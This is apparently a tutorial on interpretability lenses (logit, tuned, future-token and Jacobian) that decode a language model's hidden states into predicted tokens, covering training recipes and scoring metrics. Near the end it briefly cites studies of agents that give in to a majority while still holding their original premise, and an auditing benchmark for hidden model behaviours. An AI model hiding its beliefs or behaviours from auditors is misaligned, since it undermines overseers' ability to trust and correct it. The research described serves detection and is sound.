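# Logit lens, tuned lens and future-token lenses: predicting a language model's text from its hidden states

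## How a language model turns hidden states into words

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. To get from the input text to the next piece, it computes many long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which people can't interpret by looking at them. A lens is a fixed map that turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words give some idea of what the model is about to write or what it is processing. Lenses belong to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside trained networks.

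The oldest of these lenses is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's own last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and needs no training. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) added a trained correction before that step. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state can also be used to predict words further ahead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. This lens is used to find concepts that the model could put into words but may never write. The best lens for predicting a model's output is not the best one for showing the steps that lead to it, so the later lenses are not simply improvements on the earlier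 ones.

### From a prompt to a word

Pal and colleagues gave the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" to GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with 28 layers. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each a word or a piece of one. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). For simplicity, this example treats each of the six words in the prompt as one token, so "in" is at the sixth and last position.

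The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector of the same length, called a hidden state, at every position. For a six-word prompt that splits into six tokens, the hidden states form a grid with six columns, one for each token, and 28 rows, one for each layer. The grid has 168 hidden states, which contain almost 690,000 numbers in total.

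A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of their transformed hidden states, and adds the sum to the vector already there. It never draws on later positions. The hidden state at "Square" can therefore reflect "Madison" but not "Garden", and only the state at "in" can reflect the whole prompt. The feed-forward block, the layer's other part, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result. Belrose and colleagues write the whole layer as

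hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state going into layer l and Fₗ is what the layer adds. (The notation leaves out the other positions that attention draws on.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this.

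After layer 28, three operations turn the vector at "in" into a prediction. First, the final normalisation rescales the vector. The common form, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that Llama 2 and other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Second, the unembedding, a matrix with one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of GPT-J's 50,400 vocabulary tokens, gives each token a score called a logit. The logit is the dot product of the token's vector and the normalised hidden state, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when the two point in the same direction. Third, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the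 total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J gives "New" the highest probability. The program running the model can always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. With "New" added, the model produces "York", and the next run produces "City". Researchers who study forecasting label these steps with a forecast distance N. Counting from "in", "New" is at N=0, "York" at N=1 and "City" at N=2.

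The model makes a prediction at every position, including those within the prompt. At "Square", for example, it computes a distribution over what might follow "Madison Square". Newcomers tend to miss this, and Lincroft and colleagues found that it confused thirteen philosophy graduate students they watched working with a logit lens. No position draws on later ones, so appending "New" leaves the first six columns of the grid unchanged, and the new column can draw on all of them. If the model did any work towards predicting "York" while it was processing "in", that work is still there to use. We cannot tell from the loop alone whether it did any.

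### Why a middle layer can be decoded at all

Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output, so applying it to layer 14 might produce only noise.

Two properties of the transformer make it reasonable to decode hidden states from intermediate layers. Every hidden state has the same length, so it can be multiplied by the unembedding at any depth. Each layer also only adds to the stream, so the final logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum, normalisation aside, as one term for the embedding, one for every attention head and one for every feed-forward block, each multiplied by the unembedding. Decoding at layer 14 means leaving out the terms from later layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes the assumption behind this, which is that the logit lens treats all the remaining layers as if they contributed zero.

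The unembedding can still fail on a middle layer's vector even if it has the right length. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer begin by rotating its vector in some arbitrary way. It would lose no information, but the unembedding would turn its middle layers into garbage. The post gives two reasons why trained models don't end up like this. In a network built from steps of the form x + f(x), leaving the vector unchanged is the easiest thing to learn, so layers tend to keep using the same coordinates. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten layers each make a change of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist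 saw rough guesses in the middle layers that settled towards the final prediction, often well before the last layer.

This argument describes only tendencies. It led nostalgebraist to expect that the early layers would mostly resemble the input token, but in GPT-2 most of that resemblance disappeared after the first layer. The unembedding also doesn't simply undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a transformer with no layers, the best the two matrices could do together is predict a likely next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Belrose and colleagues found that for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, plain decoding fails to produce plausible predictions over much of the network.

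A failed decoding can look like a successful one, because any 4,096 numbers produce 50,400 scores and some token always ranks first. Even a successful decoding is partial. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. The other dimensions can carry information between layers, and much of it may never appear as a word.

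### Three things a reader may want

The least ambitious goal is to predict the next token before the last layer has run. For example, we can take the hidden state at "in" after layer 20 and check whether "New" is already at the top of the readout, the ranked list of tokens that the lens gives. We then compare the readout with the model's own final prediction, which serves as the correct answer.

A second goal is to predict words further ahead, such as "York" or "City" from the hidden state at "in", before the model has written "New". We can check these predictions too, by comparing them with the text the model goes on to write.

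One may also want to find unspoken intermediates, which are concepts that the model uses but never writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the Jacobian lens shows it at intermediate layers. Because an unspoken intermediate never appears in the output, one can't use the output to check whether the lens was right.

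A lens can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A lens that returned the model's final answer at every layer would predict the next token perfectly but would be useless for finding an unspoken intermediate such as the spider. The tuned lens is somewhat like this because it is trained to match the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with unspoken intermediates. The best layers to read also differ by task. Belrose and colleagues found that next-token readouts generally improve with depth, whereas Pal and colleagues got their best forecasts of later tokens from middle layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because the aim is to measure how close a hidden state already is to one that gives the answer, and a tuned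 lens would partly measure what later layers do with that state.

### Comparing two predictions

A lens and the model's final layer each give a probability distribution over tokens, and most claims about lenses rest on some measure of how far apart the two are. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with these invented values:

| Token | Final layer | Lens at a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1/2 | 1/8 |
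| Manhattan | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| the | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Midtown | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A token's probability is the share of the distribution, between 0 and 1, assigned to that token. The final layer gives "New" a probability of 0.5. A token's surprise, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so "New" has a surprise of 1 bit at the final layer and 3 bits under the lens.

Entropy is the average surprise when tokens are drawn from a distribution and scored with that distribution's own probabilities. The final layer's entropy is 1.75 bits, where complete certainty would give 0 and four equally likely tokens would give 2. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when tokens are drawn from one distribution and scored with the probabilities of another. Drawing from the final layer's distribution and scoring with the lens's gives 2.375 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy,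 here about 5.2, so the lens does about as badly as an even guess among five tokens. This is worse than an even guess among the four tokens in the example, because the lens puts most of its probability on the wrong ones. Researchers usually compute perplexity using the actual next tokens in a body of text, rather than another distribution.

KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the distribution that outcomes are drawn from, so it counts only the surprise added by the mismatch. Here that is 2.375 − 1.75 = 0.625 bits, and it would be zero only if the two columns were identical. Swapping the columns gives 0.5 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance, and anyone who quotes one has to say which distribution comes first.

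### Probes, and what counts as evidence

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, and an affine map also adds a constant vector. With single numbers, 2x is linear and 2x + 3 is affine. The Jacobian lens applies a linear map before the final normalisation and unembedding, while the tuned lens applies an affine map there.

A probe is a small model trained to extract information from a language model's hidden states. For example, a researcher can keep the language model frozen and train a linear classifier to predict the current word's part of speech from a hidden state. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many properties that can be extracted from a network's layers, including sentence length and semantic roles. Unlike ordinary probes, the logit lens needs no labelled examples, which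 *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes as its main convenience. The tuned lens is between the two, because Belrose and colleagues train it as a probe but use the model's own output distribution as the target. Training therefore does not reward it for learning facts that the model itself has not learned. For a model of GPT-J's size, the tuned lens's matrix for one layer has about 17 million entries, compared with 206 million for a new unembedding.

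When a probe or lens finds "spider" in a hidden state, it shows that the state and the concept are correlated, but not whether any later layer uses the concept. Causal evidence requires changing the state and observing the output, as in activation patching. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, one runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", copies the hidden state at one layer and position into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the copied state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

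A lens can read information from a hidden state that the model does not use there, as Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found in *MicroLens* with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model. On prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a lens could read "Texas" at both the token "Dallas" and the final position. Replacing the state or country with another at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the information at the final position.

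It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a hidden state lacks a word it carries. When Zahedi and colleagues asked the same model for antonyms, they pasted in the entire hidden state of a different word and got that word's antonym 80% of the time, so the state must have carried the word. Yet at layer 4 the Jacobian lens ranked the words in the antonym and translation prompts only about 200th at their own tokens, too low to be noticed by someone who looked only at the top of the readout.

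## Reading a next-token prediction from a middle layer

To run the logit lens on "Madison Square Garden is located in", we take GPT-J's hidden state at "in" after, say, layer 20, apply the final normalisation and the unembedding, and sort the 50,400 scores. Softmax doesn't change their order, so we can skip it if only the ranking matters.

Because each layer only adds its Fₗ(hₗ) to the residual stream, Belrose and colleagues can write the final logits as

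LayerNorm[hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ₊₁) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

where L is the last layer and W_U is the unembedding. So far this is exact. The logit lens sets all the F terms to zero, which leaves

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[hₗ] W_U

The normalisation comes after the sum, which affects how we should read the probabilities. Apart from its learned scale and offset, LayerNorm gives every vector the same length. If a hidden state is short compared with what later layers will add to it, the lens still scales it up to that length and may give its top token a probability of 90%, even though the later layers can easily outweigh that token. As Lincroft and colleagues warn, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and a high probability in the readout does not prevent this.

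### GPT-2 in 2020 and GPT-Neo in 2021

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2 with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots had one column per position and one row for every second layer, and each cell showed the top token. The tokens in the earliest rows were often nonsense. Later rows showed words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" at some layers and "oregressive" at later ones. After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, although the actual text continues with "billion". GPT-2's final prediction was also the comma, so the error came from the model rather than the lens.

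The top token alone leaves out much of the information in a layer's prediction, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gave to the model's final choice. In most cases, that choice was already among the top few candidates in the middle layers, even if the candidates were in the wrong order.

Some predictions appeared much later. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repetition is obvious in the prompt. At the first "plasma", later layers still ranked the input word fairly high, and nostalgebraist guessed that the model preserves rare words to copy them later. That guess doesn't easily explain why the model preserved "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 passage much less well. In another, highly repetitive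 text, the pattern showed up only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions. Finding no trace of a word in a single middle layer therefore doesn't show that the model won't write it.

After comments on the post, nostalgebraist softened the claim that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. A sharp drop after the first layer in the KL divergence between the final output and each layer's readout had suggested this. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead of the output, there was still a jump, but it was far smaller. Another commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, a model that fills in masked words, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

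The logit lens worked much less well on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook, which covered models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and tried a different decoder. Belrose and colleagues write this extension as

LayerNorm[hₗ + F_L(hₗ)] W_U

This extension skips from layer l to the last layer, runs that layer, and then decodes. The last layer includes attention, so the method also needs the layer-l hidden states at all earlier positions. Keeping the last layer plausibly helps because, as Belrose and colleagues found, the statistics of the hidden states often change sharply there, and the unembedding only receives vectors produced after that change. The extension only partly succeeded. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

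### Adding a translator

Belrose and colleagues, who revised their paper as recently as November 2025, get from the logit lens to the tuned lens in two steps. The first replaces the zero. Suppose the later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the text is. The network can come to rely on that vector as a fixed offset, and the final normalisation and unembedding never receive a hidden state without it. Setting the later updates to zero then produces an input unlike anything those operations normally handle. Belrose and colleagues add a learned constant vector bₗ instead:

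LogitLens(hₗ + bₗ)

A constant can't fix the other problem, which is that layers differ in how they use their dimensions. Hidden states often have a few "rogue dimensions" whose values vary far more than the rest, and these are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, the largest of a suite of open models from EleutherAI, two of them appear at layer 4. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. Even after they removed the two rogue dimensions, the matrices grew less alike the further apart two layers were. They therefore multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix Aₗ, which converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer:

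TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ and the bias vector bₗ together form that layer's translator. If Aₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and bₗ is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

To illustrate what a translator can do, suppose a model has hidden states of two numbers, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. The token vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". A middle layer produces the hidden state (0, 2). The translator sends (x, y) to (y, −x), a quarter turn clockwise, so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0).

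| Token | Logit lens: logit | Logit lens: probability | Tuned lens: logit | Tuned lens: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.12 |
| the | −2 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.02 |

A bias of (2, −2) would also turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), but it would fail on other inputs. For example, the quarter turn sends the hidden state (−2, 0) to (0, 2), which decodes to "Rome". Adding the bias instead gives (0, −2), for which the top prediction is "the".

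The table doesn't show why the quarter turn works. Perhaps the layer already represents "Paris" in rotated coordinates, and the translator undoes the rotation so that we read it correctly. Or perhaps the layer represents "Rome" in the ordinary coordinates and later layers change it to "Paris", in which case the translator has learned to make that change itself. Training favors neither, because the loss measures only how well the lens matches the final output.

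### Training towards the model's own output

Training adjusts only the translators. For each layer, it minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. If the model's final distribution in the example is 0.87 for "Paris", 0.12 for "Rome" and 0.02 for "the", the logit lens has a divergence of 2.16 bits and the tuned lens has zero. The model's distribution comes first in the divergence, so the loss is greatest where the model gives a token a high probability and the lens gives it very little.

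The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the passage comes from a novel in which the answer is "Rome", but the model predicts "Paris". Training on the text would push the lens towards "Rome", and the readout would no longer describe this model. With enough such examples, the lens could become a better predictor than the model itself.

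Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, showed that hidden states can hold information about what comes next that the model doesn't fully use in its output. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a letter at each step. The researchers had built the processes, so they knew the correct probability of every next letter. They then trained tuned lenses to match those probabilities instead of the model's output. For most combinations of model and process, the lenses came closer to the correct probabilities than the model's own final layer did. However, we can't use a lens trained this way to predict what the model will write.

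Training a tuned lens to match the model's own output gives it more information at each position than training it on the actual next token, because the output includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the lens relies on the same features as the model. Belrose and colleagues tested that separately by removing features from the hidden states.

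Their recipe starts every translator at the identity, so training begins from the logit lens and can only move away from it where that lowers the loss. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the same thing as h + Wh + b, with W starting at zero. In this form, weight decay shrinks W and so pulls the translator back towards the logit lens. Training then takes these steps:

1. Take text from the validation split of the model's training corpus, which resembles what the model learned from but was held out of training, and cut it into chunks of 2,048 tokens.
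2. Run the model and record its hidden states and final distribution at every position.
3. Compute the KL divergence at each layer and adjust that layer's translator by gradient descent, using 2¹⁸ (262,144) tokens per step.
4. Repeat for 250 steps while lowering the learning rate linearly from 1.0, or from 0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last layer.

The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a weight decay of 0.001 and gradients clipped to a norm of 1. The 250 steps use about 65.5 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer. This needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave a worse perplexity than a translator.

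### Results on the models of 2023

Belrose and colleagues evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens per model, using GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. These models are now old, and the largest has 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had consistently much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity tended to fall steadily from one layer to the next. Its perplexity curves also varied less between separately trained models. On the smallest BLOOM, it was better both with and without the model's last layer, so the translator provides a benefit that the 2021 extension doesn't. It also greatly reduced lens bias, the tendency to favour some tokens across a whole dataset.

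*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that plain decoding had an accuracy of about 0.05–0.08 in the middle layers, and that a learned map for each layer raised this to 0.30–0.36. The gain was confined to the middle layers because the logit lens already gave sensible readouts in the late ones. In one example, where the model had to get from "best" to "worst", the logit lens revealed the relevant processing only at layers 9–11, while the tuned lens revealed it six layers earlier. Because of how translators are trained, the translator may have supplied part of the answer, so we can't be sure that all six of those layers already had it in some other coordinates.

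Translators usually work on neighbouring layers too. Belrose and colleagues applied each translator for Pythia 12B to every other layer and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. The rise was small for nearby layers and larger for pairs of layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the rise and the similarity). Translators also transferred worse from layers with the rogue dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

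They also tested whether translators trained on a base model work on a fine-tuned one. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by further training LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta. The team trained one set of translators on LLaMA and another on Vicuna, then used both to read Vicuna with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general web text, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with the LLaMA translators than with the Vicuna ones. On a set of conversations with an assistant, the two sets did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the hidden states' coordinates very little, so anyone with a lens for a base model can try it on the chat version before training another. But Vicuna's fine-tuning was light by today's standards, and long reinforcement learning may change a model's hidden states more.

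### Fitting the hidden state instead of the output

While Belrose and colleagues were developing the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, found a cheaper way to correct for changing coordinates. They ran 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 and BERT, picked a random position in each, and recorded the hidden state there at every layer. For any two layers, they then used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimises the total of

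‖A h − h′‖²

where h is the hidden state at the earlier layer and h′ is the one at the later layer. To get a prediction, they multiply a middle layer's hidden state by the matrix that leads to the last layer and decode the result as usual.

The researchers measured top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. In the 48-layer GPT-2, their matrices beat direct decoding by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. Even in early layers, agreement was 28–45%, and the lens's top token was among the model's top ten 62–82% of the time. The difference was larger in BERT, where direct decoding scored close to zero in the first ten layers. The researchers also checked by hand whether BERT's top five tokens made grammatical sense in 50 sentences. With the matrices, 85.4% of the tokens did, compared with 52.8% without them.

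The regression differs from the tuned lens mainly in that it minimises squared error instead of KL divergence. Squared error penalises a mistake in any dimension, whether or not the unembedding uses it, so one dimension with huge values can dominate the fit. KL divergence penalises only mistakes that change the predicted probabilities. The regression also has no bias vector, but it needs no gradient descent and far less compute. It can also target any later layer, not only the output, which let Yom Din and colleagues replace stretches of GPT-2 with matrices and run the remaining layers normally. Some of these mixtures predicted the final token better than a single matrix that mapped straight to the output. When they replaced only one part of each layer, a linear substitute for attention harmed predictions least, even though it stopped positions from exchanging any information from that layer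 on.

Each of the two teams mentioned the other's work and left a comparison of the two methods' accuracy for later. The regression takes little enough compute to try first. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrank it further by replacing each matrix with a product of two narrow matrices, which together have about 2% as many entries.

### The lenses on newer models

Researchers now run both lenses on much more recent models. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, used the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". It scored "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". They note that the unembedding has only one vector for "bug", so the score doesn't separate the software sense from the insect. Balcells and colleagues trained their lenses on models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. *What do your logits know?*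 (2026) applied the 2023 recipe and all its settings to models that take both images and text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) used about 226 million tokens, more than three times as many as the original recipe, and found nearly the same loss on the training text as on held-out text. This suggests the translators had not simply memorised their training data.

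The models studied with these lenses are mostly small. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), existing logit-lens software typically runs on a single GPU or needs several passes, which in practice limits it to models below roughly 10 billion parameters. The logit lens and tuned lens also need the model's hidden states and unembedding, so outsiders can't use them on models whose developers keep the weights private.

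Newer work has also found a weakness in trained lenses: the readout can depend on the text used for fitting. He and colleagues fitted one set of lenses on English text and another on Chinese, using a regression similar to that of Yom Din and colleagues. For the same hidden states in Qwen3.5-9B, the two sets disagreed on the top token for as many as 94% of prompts. Yom Din and colleagues had found little sign of this dependence, but both of their datasets were in English. When they fitted matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, GPT-2's top-1 agreement fell by only 5.5–8% in relative terms. If a trained lens returns English words for a Chinese prompt, this is therefore weak evidence that the model is working in English. The logit lens avoids the problem because it requires no fitting.

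To check whether a prediction depends on the lens's training corpus, one can read the same prompts with lenses trained on different texts. *Tuned Lenses*, by chutommy, includes eleven ready-made lenses for OLMo-3 7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with two or three training corpora for each model. If a token ranks first under all of a model's lenses, its rank is less likely to be due to the choice of corpus.

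### Choosing what to read and whether to train

To see the first word of an answer, we read the last position of the prompt. In a chat model, this is usually a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, not the user's last word. The readout covers a single token, so we have to look for the first piece of a longer word. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and it is easy to look up the wrong one. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display as a grid of layers and positions, where each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability or rank. To follow a specific word, it is better to plot that word's rank, because this shows it rising, say from 500th to 5th place, before it reaches the top.

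Within a layer, the standard choice is to read the residual stream after the feed-forward block and before the next layer's normalisation, as Balcells and colleagues do. Reading it between attention and the feed-forward block as well shows which of the two changed the ranking. One can also decode only what a single part adds to the stream, to see which tokens that part promotes. This isn't a next-token prediction, because it leaves out everything else in the stream. *transformer-utils*, a software package for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, can extract the output of any attention or feed-forward part, and saves time by not running the layers after it.

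Small differences in layer numbering and in how logits are computed can make two readouts hard to compare. Balcells and colleagues number the output of the first layer 0, while Yom Din and colleagues number the embeddings 0, so "layer 12" is one layer earlier in Yom Din and colleagues' numbering. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use hidden states after normalisation but before its learned pointwise step. Gemma 4 passes its logits through a function that limits large values, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Mistakes of this kind can be caught by checking the logit lens after the last layer, where it must reproduce the model's output exactly because there are no updates left to set to zero. If it doesn't, the normalisation or the layer number is probably wrong. Both lenses are designed for models that normalise at the start of each layer's parts, as most now do, so Belrose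 and colleagues left out OPT 350M, which normalises afterwards.

It makes sense to run the logit lens first, as it takes almost no compute. A translator is worth training if the aim is to predict the output and the logit lens gives implausible tokens at the layers of interest. In late layers a translator adds little, and for some questions it makes no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts and found no significant effect on its results, although this was an exploratory check with a single training run. *LatentLens* tried tuned lenses at the positions where a model processes parts of an image. They were 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens for one pairing of language model and image encoder and worse for the other three. This may be partly because the translators were trained on only about 1.15 million positions,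 less than 2% of what the 2023 recipe uses.

Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of translators in less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. levmckinney (2023), in *pythia-160m-deduped*, logged a 3-hour-38-minute run on a single A10 GPU for a model of only 160 million parameters. Storage grows with the square of the hidden state's length. For a model of GPT-J's shape, the 28 matrices have about 470 million entries, which take up 1.9 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

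FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* is a free library that trains, evaluates and plots these lenses. Its guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, gives one command for training and one for evaluation. If the language model is too large for one GPU, the library can split it across several. It can also load the model's weights in 8-bit form, which takes about half the memory of the usual 16 bits, but it can't combine this with splitting the model.

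## Measuring how well a lens predicts the model's output

The usual way to check how far to trust a lens's readouts is to compare them with the model's final distribution at many positions and average the result. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give conflicting results for the same layer.

The example in the table uses an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a lens applied to an early, a middle and a late layer. The lower rows give the scores explained below.

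| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Rome | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top-1 agreement | no | no | yes | yes |
| Precision@2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprisal (bits) | 4.32 | 2.32 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 1.74 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
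| Entropy (bits) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.26 |

At the middle layer, as at the early layer, the lens's top token doesn't match the model's final top token. Measured by KL divergence, though, the middle layer has closed 84% of the early layer's gap to the final distribution. The claim that the model has more or less settled on "Paris" by the middle layer could therefore be right by KL divergence but wrong by top-1 agreement.

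In the formulas below, p(v) is the probability that the model's final layer gives token v at a given position, and q(v) is the probability that the lens gives the same token there.

### Scores based on the top token

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where

argmax q(v) = argmax p(v)

where argmax means the token with the highest probability. It suits the usual grid display, which shows only the top token in each cell. Its weakness is that it ignores near misses. "Paris" trails "Rome" by only 0.05 in the middle layer and trails "the" by 0.50 in the early layer, but both count as failures. It also ignores confidence, so a lens that gives the right token 2% and everything else less scores as well as one that gives it 99%.

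Precision@k is more lenient. Yom Din and colleagues count a success if the lens's top token is among the k tokens that the model ranks highest. With k = 1, this is top-1 agreement. With k = 2, the middle layer's top token, "Rome", counts as a success because the model ranks it second. A large k can be too lenient when the model is nearly certain. If the model gives "York" a probability of 0.999, the next nine tokens share at most 0.001, yet any of them would count as a success at k = 10.

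Some researchers use the reverse measure, which checks whether the model's top token is among the lens's top k. The two measures can differ widely. If the model ranks "Paris" first and "Rome" second, a lens that ranks "Rome" first and "Paris" 300th passes Yom Din and colleagues' precision@2 but fails the reverse test. The reverse measure is the right one when looking for a particular word in a readout.

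The result can depend on how many of a lens's top tokens are checked (k). *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether language-model agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise behind their original view, by looking for the relevant concept among a lens's top k tokens. With k = 10, the main score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the three other models. With k = 500, it was 0.70 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.21 and 0.56 for the others. Comparing ranks directly avoids having to choose k. The Jacobian lens ranked the relevant concept above a control concept in all four models, by a factor of about 3 to 25.

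Yom Din and colleagues also report surprisal, which Pal and colleagues adopted for their forecasts of later tokens. If t is the lens's top token, its surprisal is

−log₂ p(t)

Surprisal is computed from the probability the model gives to the lens's top token. A lens that picks "Rome" gets a lower surprisal than one that picks "the", because the model gives "Rome" a higher probability. But surprisal, too, depends only on the readout's top token, which is why the late layer and the final layer both score 0.51 in the table. This is the lowest possible score at this position, since the model gives its own top token, "Paris", a probability of only 0.70. Average surprisal is therefore lower on texts where the model is more certain, even if the lens is no better. To compare models or datasets, one should first subtract the surprisal of the model's own top token.

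### Scores based on the whole distribution

KL divergence compares every probability:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

KL divergence is low when the lens assigns probabilities close to the model's, including to second and third choices. The single value doesn't show which tokens caused a mismatch, and it can be high even when the lens has the right top token. If the model gives "Paris" 0.99 while the lens gives it 0.02 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens, both rank "Paris" first, but the divergence is more than 5 bits.

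The tuned lens is trained to minimise KL divergence, so a fair comparison with the logit lens needs at least one other metric. Units also cause confusion, because many programs use natural logarithms and report nats rather than bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Researchers sometimes look for high divergence. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, gave an auditing agent logit-lens readouts from layer 50 on 50 held-out prompts. The readouts covered only positions where the KL divergence between the readout and the final output exceeded 12, meaning the lens predicted the output very poorly.

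Perplexity replaces the model's distribution with the text. If xₜ is the token that actually comes next at position t, then over T positions

perplexity = 2^(−(1/T) Σ log₂ q(xₜ))

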